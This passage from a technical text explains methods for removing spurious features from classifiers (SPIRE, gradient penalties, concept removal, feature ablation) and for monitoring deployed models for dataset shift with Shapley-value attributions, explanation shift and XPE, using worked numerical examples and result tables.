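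SPIRE first measures how much the network relies on people in a photo to detect a racket. It covers the people in photos that contain both and counts how often the network's answer about the racket changes. The answer changed 63% of the time. SPIRE repeats this for other pairs of objects and ranks the results, and the operator decides which patterns are spurious. This is more reliable than reading heat maps. One heat map suggested that the network did not rely on the person, yet the network missed the racket once the person was covered.

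Adding only the covered photos to the training data could teach the network that grey boxes mean rackets, because every photo with a grey box would contain a racket. SPIRE avoids this by adding and removing both people and rackets. The table illustrates this with 200 photos, in which 90% of those with a person also contain a racket. The middle column shows an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random.

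| Photo contains | Original | Random removal | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

After random removal, 62% of the photos with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so the presence of a person still predicts a racket. SPIRE brings both figures to 50% by making 40 edited copies of each of four kinds. It removes either the person or the racket from photos with both, and adds either a person or a racket to photos with neither. Half of the photos with a removed object contain a racket, and so do half of those with an added object, so traces of the editing don't predict whether a photo contains a racket.

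This doesn't work as well when the two objects rarely appear together. SPIRE still balances the four groups, but every photo with an added object then contains the target and every photo with a removed object lacks it, so the network could learn to recognise the editing.

On the full COCO collection, Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. In one pair, the presence of a cat made the network less likely to detect a tie. They retrained the network's last layer to repair all 29 at once. The table gives average precision, including on UnRel and SpatialSense, two collections of objects in unusual settings that they used only for testing.

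| Test photos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original mix | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, balanced mix | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |

A real repair should produce a small loss on the original mix and gains elsewhere. But the gains here are modest, and the one on SpatialSense is smaller than the variation between runs. SPIRE did much better on a single strong pattern, in a network that relied partly on airplanes to tell runways from streets. Average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced mix and fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original mix.

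SPIRE's main drawback is that someone has to outline the objects in every photo or accept rougher outlines from another program. An operator also can't use correlations alone to choose which pairs of objects to balance. When Plumb and colleagues created strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, 5 of those correlations did little or no harm to the network. But in the full collection, the network relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes, even though people and toothbrushes were almost uncorrelated.

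### Penalising the wrong reasons

A third option is to keep the misleading data and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the parts of an input that should not matter. A_nd is 1 if input d of example n is marked and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

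The first term penalises wrong answers, as in ordinary training, where p_nk is the predicted probability of class k and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises wrong reasons, using a derivative that measures how much a small change to a marked input x_nd would change the log probabilities. The third term is a common penalty that keeps the model's parameters θ small.

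Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and a marked feature has a weight of 2 in the log odds. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to that feature is then 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. If training shifts half of this weight to an unmarked feature and the prediction stays at 0.9, the derivative becomes −0.8 and its square 0.64, which reduces the penalty by three-quarters.

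Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

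The strength of the penalty, λ₁, can't be chosen by accuracy on ordinary held-out data, because a model can score well on those data while relying on the same wrong features. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far larger penalty made the model's predictions no better than guesses.

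Marking every example would take a lot of work. On a set of tiny artificial images, a network needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked examples.

The method can also search for alternatives when nobody knows which inputs to mark. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second model that must avoid them, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the digits, the second network stopped relying on the squares, but some later ones used them again. An expert therefore has to compare the models and choose one, and held-out accuracy is not enough to decide which.

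The penalty only limits the response to small changes in an input, so a network could satisfy it and still respond to a large change, such as the removal of a whole object. Marking also works only for features that have a location, such as a grey square, which rules out features like the lack of detail in a blurred image. When Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five earlier methods, including this penalty, SPIRE improved accuracy on balanced data the most.

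Later work turned this into a repeated exchange called explanatory interactive learning, in which the model shows its reasons for a decision, a person corrects them, and training takes the correction into account. One version, ProtoPDebug, asks people to pick out image patches that the model should forget and penalises the model for responding to them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of photos in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land, was 71.9% before the repair and 71.6% afterwards, so the corrections had no measurable benefit.

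### Removing named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are easier to correct because they compute their answers from scores for named concepts. For example, an operator can read the list of concepts in a bird classifier and delete "beach" without marking any pixels.

Enouen and Galhotra identify two problems with only deleting spurious concepts. The remaining concepts may contain some of the same information as the deleted ones, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have little else to use. They asked six people to remove spurious concepts from two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by typical image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30 concepts described in words. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another set of photos with a known spurious correlation.

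| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove, then retrain as usual | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Remove, then retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but damaged Post-hoc CBM, probably because Post-hoc CBM had few other concepts to use. Ordinary retraining replaced the removed concepts with other wrong ones. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM had used "beach", "sea" and "harbor" to identify waterbirds and "forest" to identify landbirds. After people removed such concepts, retraining made "water" and "bamboo" important instead.

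CBDebug, their own method, uses the deleted concepts to decide which training images should count more. It first records how strongly each image activates those concepts. It then makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any connection between concept and class, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If η is the probability that a record comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets a weight of

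u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose a dataset has 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 45 on land and 5 on water. Shuffling the labels gives about 25 images of each combination of bird and background. For a waterbird on water, an ideal classifier would then give η = 25/(25 + 45), so each of these images gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. Each waterbird on land gets a weight of 25/5 = 5. The 45 common waterbird images now count as 25 in total, and so do the 5 rare ones. The same holds for landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

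With only five rare images, the model could depend on the details of each one. CBDebug therefore also edits images with low weights. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on water without changing the label.

CBDebug did best in every column of the table, but its results on Post-hoc CBM are unstable. Its 51.9% on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so an operator who runs the repair once could get a model much better or worse than the average. Using the weights without the edited images gave a slightly higher 55.6%.

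Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model to choose which concepts to remove. With those choices, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity photos from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. This is a good trade if the operator needs the model to work for every group, but it makes the model less accurate for most of the people in the photos.

### Switching off internal features

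Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but tools such as sparse autoencoders can supply something similar. In SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, a person judges which internal features are irrelevant to the task and ablates them. This doesn't require examples in which the spurious feature fails to predict the label, which are often the hardest examples to find.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar repair to a large image classifier. Freight cars in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, often have graffiti on them. The researchers traced which features contributed most to the classifier's answer for one such photo and found a graffiti feature that fed into the "freight car" score. They made similar repairs for seven classes, using one photo and ablating one feature for each.

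| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The AUC measures how well the class score separates photos of the real object from photos of only the spurious feature. It is more informative than overall accuracy because the seven classes are only 0.7% of ImageNet's 1,000. If accuracy fell by ten percentage points on all seven, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.07 points. The unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the repair did little damage to the other classes, but not that the model still recognises freight cars without graffiti.

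SpuFix, from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), starts from all the training images of a class. It splits the class score into components, people label the spurious ones, and SpuFix removes those components from the score. The repair doesn't require relabeling the training images, and it can be transferred to other ImageNet classifiers. Repairing the model from one photo was much quicker and achieved most of SpuFix's improvement in AUC.

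A 2026 method needs no photos at all. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, examine CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They take the weight matrix W that determines what information an attention head passes on and split it into separate directions:

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The head reads information along direction u_i and writes it along v_i, and σ_i is the strength of that connection. The method describes each direction with words whose combined CLIP representations approximate it. For example, one direction got the labels "ocean beach" and "surf culture". A language model then picks the directions related to backgrounds, and the method sets their σ_i to zero.

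| CLIP on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This result is much more convincing because removing random directions didn't help. Most of the improvement came from the cruder method of removing whole heads, and the finer split added only 2.6 points to worst-group accuracy. Background is also an easy target, because a language model can classify "ocean beach" as irrelevant to identifying birds, but it might miss a misleading measurement in a medical model.

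Such repairs depend on how well the network separates spurious information from useful information. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) removed individual neurons that responded mostly to the background. This raised worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50, even when only 50 neurons remained. It worsened results for DINOv2, a newer model, most likely because that model's neurons mix both kinds of information.

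An operator can also reduce the influence of spurious features without deleting anything, by retraining only the last layer. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that this consistently improved performance on the worst group or on the genuine part of the task, mainly by reducing the weight of spurious neurons relative to useful ones. Because the spurious neurons remain in the model, further training on biased data could make it rely on them again.

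### When removal makes a model worse

Khani and Liang show that a model may not improve when it stops using a spurious feature, even if the other features completely determine the answer and removing the spurious one leaves them intact.

In the paper's simplest example, the true answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. This training example contains no information about the effect of z₂.

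Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With s, they are 1 for z₁ and 1 for s, so the model predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. Including the spurious feature therefore gives z₂ an effective weight of α, when its true effect is 2. Deleting s changes that weight to 0, which makes the model worse if α is 1.5 and better if α is −2. The operator can't tell which case applies from this training example, because s and y would be the same in both.

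Removing the separate input for earrings lowered average accuracy on the celebrity photos from 83.5% to 82.5%, but had a much larger effect on each group.

| Group | Share of photos | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

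This looks like a success for an operator who wants the model to work for everyone. The model became less accurate on the groups for which earrings had been a reliable clue, but its accuracy on the worst group rose by almost 26 points. The paper's title is accurate, but the results are a better reason to avoid judging a repair by average accuracy than to avoid making the repair.

A test on toxic comments gives more reason for concern. Khani and Liang hid identity words, such as "gay" and "black", from a classifier that detects toxic comments. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing the word fell by 40. The repair therefore protected gay people who mentioned their identity but let through far more abuse aimed at them. Some of the loss may come from bad labels, since raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

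These experiments used small training sets of 1,000 labelled photos and 500 labelled comments. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because more examples leave fewer effects undetermined. An operator with plenty of varied data should therefore lose less by removing a feature.

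Khani and Liang also propose a remedy that uses unlabelled data. The model with the spurious feature labels 50,000 new photos, and a second model learns from these labels without seeing the feature. On the celebrity photos, this restored average accuracy to 83.2% and kept accuracy on the earrings-only group at 58.7%. But in their linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, because it learns to reconstruct the spurious feature from the others. This is fine if the only concern is that the feature will be unavailable when the model is used. If the feature is a bad reason for a decision, as asthma is for sending a patient home, the method could recreate the inhaler problem by design.

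The harm done by removing a feature also depends on what the feature contributes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the answer from features that are necessary but not sufficient. Word overlap is necessary but not sufficient for deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor paid the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer paid the doctor", although they share every word, but a model still has to compare the words to determine this. Removing information about overlap from a model's internal representation greatly reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap is misleading, while removing information about punctuation, an irrelevant feature, had little effect.

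For features like word overlap, changing the training examples is a better repair than removing the feature. Sentence pairs that share many words, but in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second, would teach the model that overlap isn't enough. The model could still use overlap along with word order.

### Checking that the repair worked

Worst-group accuracy is a good first check, but the worst group is often small. Plumb and colleagues searched for extra photos until each of their groups had at least 30. With 30 photos and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so an apparent improvement of 10 points could easily be chance. Someone also has to label the groups, which is impossible for a feature that nobody has noticed.

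The difference in accuracy between groups can be misleading by itself. If a network finds 90% of rackets in photos with people and 40% in photos without, a bad repair could reduce the first figure to 45% and leave the second unchanged. The gap would shrink from 50 points to 5, even though accuracy improved in neither group. Two of the earlier methods in the SPIRE comparison reduced such gaps but also lowered accuracy on balanced data, so an operator should check the accuracy of every group.

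The test images should also be unedited. A network trained on edited photos may learn to recognise the edits and then do well on edited test photos for the wrong reason. Plumb and colleagues used only unedited photos for nearly all their tests. The exception was a test on edited photos of skin lesions, where brightly coloured stickers revealed the diagnosis, because too few malignant lesions in the data had stickers. The improvement they report on that test is therefore less certain.

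Testing a model on data from another source can reveal problems that tests on the original data miss, but only if the spurious feature is missing or misleading in the new data. If a second hospital also prints tags on the X-rays of its sicker patients, testing on those X-rays would not expose a model that relies on tags. New sources also differ in other ways, so the operator should test the original and repaired models on the same new data and compare their scores. A low score for the repaired model alone could just mean that the new data are harder.

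The last check is to search for substitutes for the deleted feature, using the same methods that found the original fault. For a concept bottleneck model, this can be as simple as reading the new list of important concepts, which revealed the switch to "water" and "bamboo". For other models, the operator can try to predict that feature from the remaining inputs or from the network's activations, as the winners of the mammography contest did with the patient IDs.

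A successful prediction shows that a substitute is available, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the operator has to change the suspected substitute and see whether the decisions change. In the pneumonia example, switching on a patient's inhaler entry would lower the predicted risk from 9.9% to 5.5%, even though the model no longer has an asthma column.

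## Monitoring decisions after deployment

A model can get worse after deployment even if nobody modifies it, because the people, instruments or prices behind its data change. Monitoring means checking the model's inputs, decisions and errors over time. The checks an operator can run depend mostly on when the true outcomes become known. A hospital that predicts how long an operation will take learns the actual duration the same day. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

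### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift can change the mix of inputs, P(x); the frequency of each outcome, P(y); or the frequency of each outcome for a given input, P(y given x).

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A model that learned from coughs recorded in quiet hospital rooms receives recordings from phones |
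| Label shift | P(y) | What cases with each outcome look like, P(x given y) | Pneumonia becomes rarer after the winter |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Apartments in city centres lose value in a pandemic, though the apartments are the same |

The cough and apartment examples come from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis on monitoring models before outcomes are known. Real changes often mix all three kinds.

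Covariate shift does harm when the model handles the new kinds of input badly. Label shift changes how much an operator can trust a positive result. Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model flags 80 of them and 90 others, so 47% of its positive results are correct. If only 10 have pneumonia, it flags 8 of them and 99 others, so 7% are correct. Concept shift is the most serious of the three because the rule the model learned is no longer true.

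The measured harm varies widely. Performance fell only slightly on average with the passage of time in Roth's comparison, while the newsgroup classifier was barely better than guessing on web pages. Mougan Navarro also cites Zillow, a US property company, as a warning of what a declining model can cost, but gives no figure for how much less accurate its price estimates had become.

### Shapley values

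Most of the monitoring methods in this section use Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution that comes from game theory. They divide a prediction among the features in the way that a group of players might divide their winnings. Let v(S) be the model's prediction when it receives the real values of the features in a set S and stand-in values for the rest. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

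where p is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is the average over every order in which the features could join.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways. For example, a hypothetical model might predict that a typical operation will last 100 minutes, or 120 if the patient has a general anaesthetic, 140 if the operation is on the heart, and 190 if both are true.

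| Order | Added by the anaesthetic | Added by the heart operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic first | 20 | 70 |
| Heart operation first | 50 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 55 |

The two values add up to 90 minutes, the difference between 190 and 100. This holds for any model, so the values always account for the full prediction.

The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, which makes the formula far too slow for a model with hundreds of features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, an algorithm that quickly computes exact values for models built from decision trees, which are among the most common models for data in tables. Exact values are particularly useful for monitoring because they have no sampling noise. If an operator used LIME instead, some of the difference between two weeks' explanations could come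 from LIME's random copies.

Shapley values also depend on how the stand-in values are chosen. Suppose a pneumonia model uses whether a patient has an inhaler but not whether they have asthma, and the two usually occur together. If the stand-ins are chosen without regard to this link, asthma gets a Shapley value of zero. If they preserve it, asthma gets some of the credit, because patients with asthma are more likely to have an inhaler. The first method seems better for monitoring, since a change in a feature the model doesn't use then can't set off an alarm.

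### Dividing the error instead of the prediction

When outcomes are known, an operator can measure the model's average error directly. To find out which feature causes the error, Lundberg and colleagues replace the prediction in the Shapley formula with the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. A feature then gets a negative value if using it made the prediction better and a positive value if using it made the prediction worse.

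Suppose the heart operation with a general anaesthetic lasts 170 minutes. The squared error is (170 − 100)² = 4,900 with neither feature, 2,500 with the anaesthetic alone, 900 with the heart operation alone and 400 with both. Averaging each feature's effect on the squared error over the two orders in which the features can be added gives −1,450 for the anaesthetic and −3,050 for the heart operation. Both features reduced the squared error, by 4,500 in total.

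Now suppose that surgeons adopt a faster technique and the same operation lasts only 110 minutes.

| | 170 minutes | 110 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error without either feature | 4,900 | 100 |
| Squared error with both | 400 | 6,400 |
| Share of the anaesthetic | −1,450 | +2,750 |
| Share of the heart operation | −3,050 | +3,550 |

The prediction is 190 minutes in both cases, with the same ordinary Shapley values of 35 and 55. Only dividing the error among the features shows that they have started to make the prediction less accurate.

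### Faults in the hospital data

Lundberg and colleagues tried this kind of monitoring on records of 147,000 operations at two large hospitals from 2012 to 2016. A tree-based model used 2,185 features to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room. The team trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three to simulate deployment in a hospital.

The researchers introduced the first fault deliberately by swapping the codes of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. This is a typical mistake when someone changes the software that feeds a model. The swap was not visible in the plot of average error, smoothed over 1,000 neighbouring operations, but in the plot of the error due to the "room 6" feature, the values changed from negative to positive at that point.

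The fault was hard to see in the average because few operations took place in those two rooms. If 2% of operations are affected and their squared error doubles, the overall average might rise by only 2%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The swap might not show up in simple statistics on the inputs either. If surgeons use the two rooms equally often, each code is as common after the swap as before.

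The team knew where to look for the planted fault, so finding it shows only that the method can reveal such a mistake. Two faults that nobody had planted are better evidence. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the error due to the "general anaesthesia" feature rose sharply and then fell. The team checked the hospital records and found that the type of anaesthetic was missing for some operations at one hospital. The system normally filled it in when staff completed a note about starting the anaesthetic, but a configuration problem had temporarily stopped this, and nobody had noticed during data cleaning.

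The other fault developed slowly. One feature marked operations that treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by scarring tissue around the veins that enter the heart. The feature lowered the model's error during training and early deployment but raised it by the end, because these operations had become much shorter. The hospital had started to use a catheter that freezes the tissue instead of burning it point by point, the burning catheters had improved, and specialised technologists had cut the preparation time. This is an example of concept shift, because the same entry in the record now went with a shorter operation.

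Testing 2,185 features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 109 false alarms per round. Dividing 5% by 2,185 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.00002. The heart feature's change between early and late operations has a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, far below that threshold. Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many other plots looked suspicious but revealed no problem, so it is unclear how much work an operator would waste on false alarms.

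### Comparing old and new attributions

Without outcomes, an operator has no error to divide, but can still compare the inputs or the predictions with those from training. Comparing inputs can flag a harmless change in an input that the model ignores, and comparing predictions can miss changes in two important inputs that cancel out. Mougan Navarro compares the attributions instead, and calls a difference between the old and new ones "explanation shift".

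The method computes Shapley values for old cases that the model did not train on, and for new cases. It labels the old values 0 and the new ones 1, then trains a second model, the detector, to tell them apart. The detector's AUC on cases it has not seen signals change. An AUC near 0.5 means the old and new values look alike, and an AUC near 1 means they are easy to distinguish. If the detector is a simple linear model, its weights also indicate which features changed.

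One example in the thesis uses the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and x₂ lies between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. In the new data, x₁ is higher by 1 and x₂ is lower by 1. For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's attribution is its weight times the distance of its value from its old average.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
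|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old case | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Same case after the shift | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | +1.2 | −1.1 |

The predictions have the same distribution before and after the change, so an operator who monitored only predictions would notice nothing. The attributions of x₁ were between −0.5 and +0.5 and are now between +0.5 and +1.5. A detector can separate the old attributions from the new ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

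This shows that attributions contain information that predictions lack, but it is weak evidence that the alarm is useful. A separate test on each input would also have found the shift. In the thesis's example, the true outcome is still x₁ + x₂, so the model is as accurate as before and a harmless change triggers the alarm.

Other changes don't show up when each input is checked separately. *Explanation Shift* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, gives an example in which two inputs are uncorrelated in the old data but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. The thesis repeats this example with 50,000 cases from each dataset and a model that learned the product x₁ · x₂. Separate tests on the inputs found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

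That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because when a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, each attribution is half the prediction. If the attributions have shifted, the predictions must have shifted too, so an operator could have found the change from the predictions without computing Shapley values.

Ignoring irrelevant changes is a more practical advantage. When Mougan Navarro added 1 to a column of random noise that had no influence on the outcome, a test on that column raised an alarm, while tests on the predictions and attributions did not. That alarm might have led an operator to retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

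### Results against simpler monitors

The thesis compares explanation shift with several ways of monitoring inputs and predictions. In one experiment, the correlation between two inputs gradually increases. In another, a model predicts income from census data, and a growing share of the new cases comes from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. A good monitor's reading should rise steadily as the shift grows, so the table gives the correlation between the reading and the size of the shift.

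| What the monitor compares | Correlated inputs | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a detector | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a detector | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attributions, with a detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

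Explanation shift is the only method at 0.98 or above in every column, but measuring the distance between old and new predictions comes very close and is much simpler. The low score for all inputs together may also depend on the detector, since a linear one cannot detect a change in the correlation between two inputs. A high correlation in the table means the monitor's reading follows the size of the shift. It does not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms or whether the model has become less accurate.

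The better reason to monitor attributions is that they help an operator find the cause of a change. Mougan Navarro trained an income model on 2014 data from California and compared its attributions with those for every US state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The attributions differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from the place-of-birth feature. When the same kind of model predicted long commutes instead, they differed most for Kansas. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can't detect this difference between the two models, because it doesn't measure how each one uses the inputs.

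### Why concept shift stays invisible

Suppose a model has correctly learned that y = 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs average 2. For a case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 7, with attributions of 2 × (3 − 2) = +2 for x₁ and 1 × (1 − 2) = −1 for x₂. The true relation then changes to y = x₁ + 2x₂, so the outcome for the same case becomes 5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
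| Prediction | 7 | 7 |
| Attributions | +2 and −1 | +2 and −1 |
| True outcome | 7 | 5 |

An attribution depends on the model, the input and the stand-in values. None of these has changed, so the detector's AUC stays at about 0.5 while the error grows. A better explanation method would not help, because the only evidence of the change is in outcomes that nobody has collected. This kind of monitor would most likely not have detected the faster heart operations.

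If new outcomes are available, an operator can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with the old model's. In this example, the second model's attributions for the same case are +1 and −2, which shows that x₂ has gained influence. By then, however, the operator would already have been able to detect the problem from the old model's rising error.

The practical solution is to deliberately collect some outcomes. A clinic can pay a specialist to check a random sample of cases each month. With 400 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would stand out. Some outcomes exist only if the operator creates them. Mougan Navarro describes a lender that grants loans to randomly chosen applicants regardless of the model's recommendation, and points out that this has financial and social downsides. Some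 of those applicants will take on debts they can't repay.

### Estimating which shift does the damage

Explanation shift shows that the model is using its features differently, but does not by itself show that the model has become less accurate. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), a method intended to estimate the loss of accuracy and divide it among the features that shifted.

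XPE first pairs each new case with an old one using optimal transport, a mathematical technique that matches two collections of points so that the total distance between partners, usually squared, is as small as possible. The old case represents what the new one would have looked like before the shift, and XPE assumes that both have the same true outcome. It then changes the features from their old values to their new ones in every possible combination, and calculates Shapley values for the resulting change in loss.

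In the earlier example model, f = x₁ + x₂, a new case (5, 2) has the partner (2, 3), whose known outcome is 5.

| Features at their new values | Prediction | Squared error against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 8 | 9 |
| x₂ only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |

The share of x₁ is the average of 9 − 0 and 4 − 1, which is 6. The share of x₂ is the average of 1 − 0 and 4 − 9, which is −2, so the shift in x₂ offset part of the damage caused by the shift in x₁.

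The analysis depends on the borrowed outcome being correct. If x₁ rose because a sensor is faulty, the true outcome is still 5 and the analysis is right. If x₁ really rose and the outcome rose with it to 7, XPE reports an error that the model didn't make. Decker and colleagues prove that when the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the chances of each outcome differ by at most ε between a case and its partner, the estimated loss is wrong by at most 2ε. This is reassuring for dirty lenses and broken sensors, which change the input without changing the thing it measures, but it doesn't help with concept shift.

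The tests of XPE used small images with added fog, spatter, zigzag lines and other disturbances. One test restored parts of the original in each image and measured how well the attributed damage matched the real change in loss. Another deleted the 5% of pixels with the most attributed damage, retrained the model, and measured how much of the performance drop remained. The comparison method uses only the difference between the ordinary attributions for the original and disturbed versions of an image.

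| Images | Match with real damage, XPE | Match, change in attributions | Drop remaining, XPE | Drop remaining, change in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.45–0.82 | 0.01–0.32 | 37% | 212% |
| Clothing | 0.58–0.82 | 0.00–0.06 | 20% | 77% |
| Organ scans | 0.27–0.81 | 0.01–0.12 | 48% | 60% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.25–0.79 | −0.01–0.08 | 96% | 200% |

The matches are correlations across eight kinds of disturbance. XPE is clearly better, and the low figures in the third column suggest that a change in attributions is a poor sign of lost accuracy. On the chest X-rays, though, deleting the pixels that XPE identified as responsible removed almost none of the drop, so an explanation can match the damage reasonably well without pointing to a repair.

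XPE did worse on tabular data, the kind that most monitoring products handle. Decker and colleagues marked a quarter of the values in one column as missing, filled the gaps with the column's average, and measured the correlation between the damage XPE attributed to the column and the actual damage. Across four datasets with two models each, the correlation was 0.43 in one case and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the other seven. They describe XPE as consistently better than the alternatives, which is largely true, but a correlation of 0.05 is too weak to act on.

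A variant called XPPE measures how uncertain the model's predictions become, so it doesn't need the borrowed outcome. It assumes that a less certain model is less accurate, so it would miss a model that is confidently wrong. It did better than XPE in some of the tests on tabular data, with correlations of up to 0.42.

### How a commercial alert works

Decker and colleagues name Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI among the services that monitor feature attributions. They add that it is unclear when such monitoring reliably signals a real loss of performance.

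Amazon's monitor compares the order of the features. It ranks them by importance in the training data and again in the live data, then calculates a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which comes from the evaluation of search engines:

NDCG = [ Σ_i a(live feature i) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ_i a(training feature i) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here a is a feature's importance in the training data, and i is its place in the live or training ranking. The logarithm gives the most weight to the top places. The score is 1 if the order has not changed. Amazon's documentation describes an automatic alert when the score falls below 0.90.

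Suppose a lending model's feature importances in training are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for age. The denominator of the formula is then 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.79.

| Live order | Top half of the formula | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
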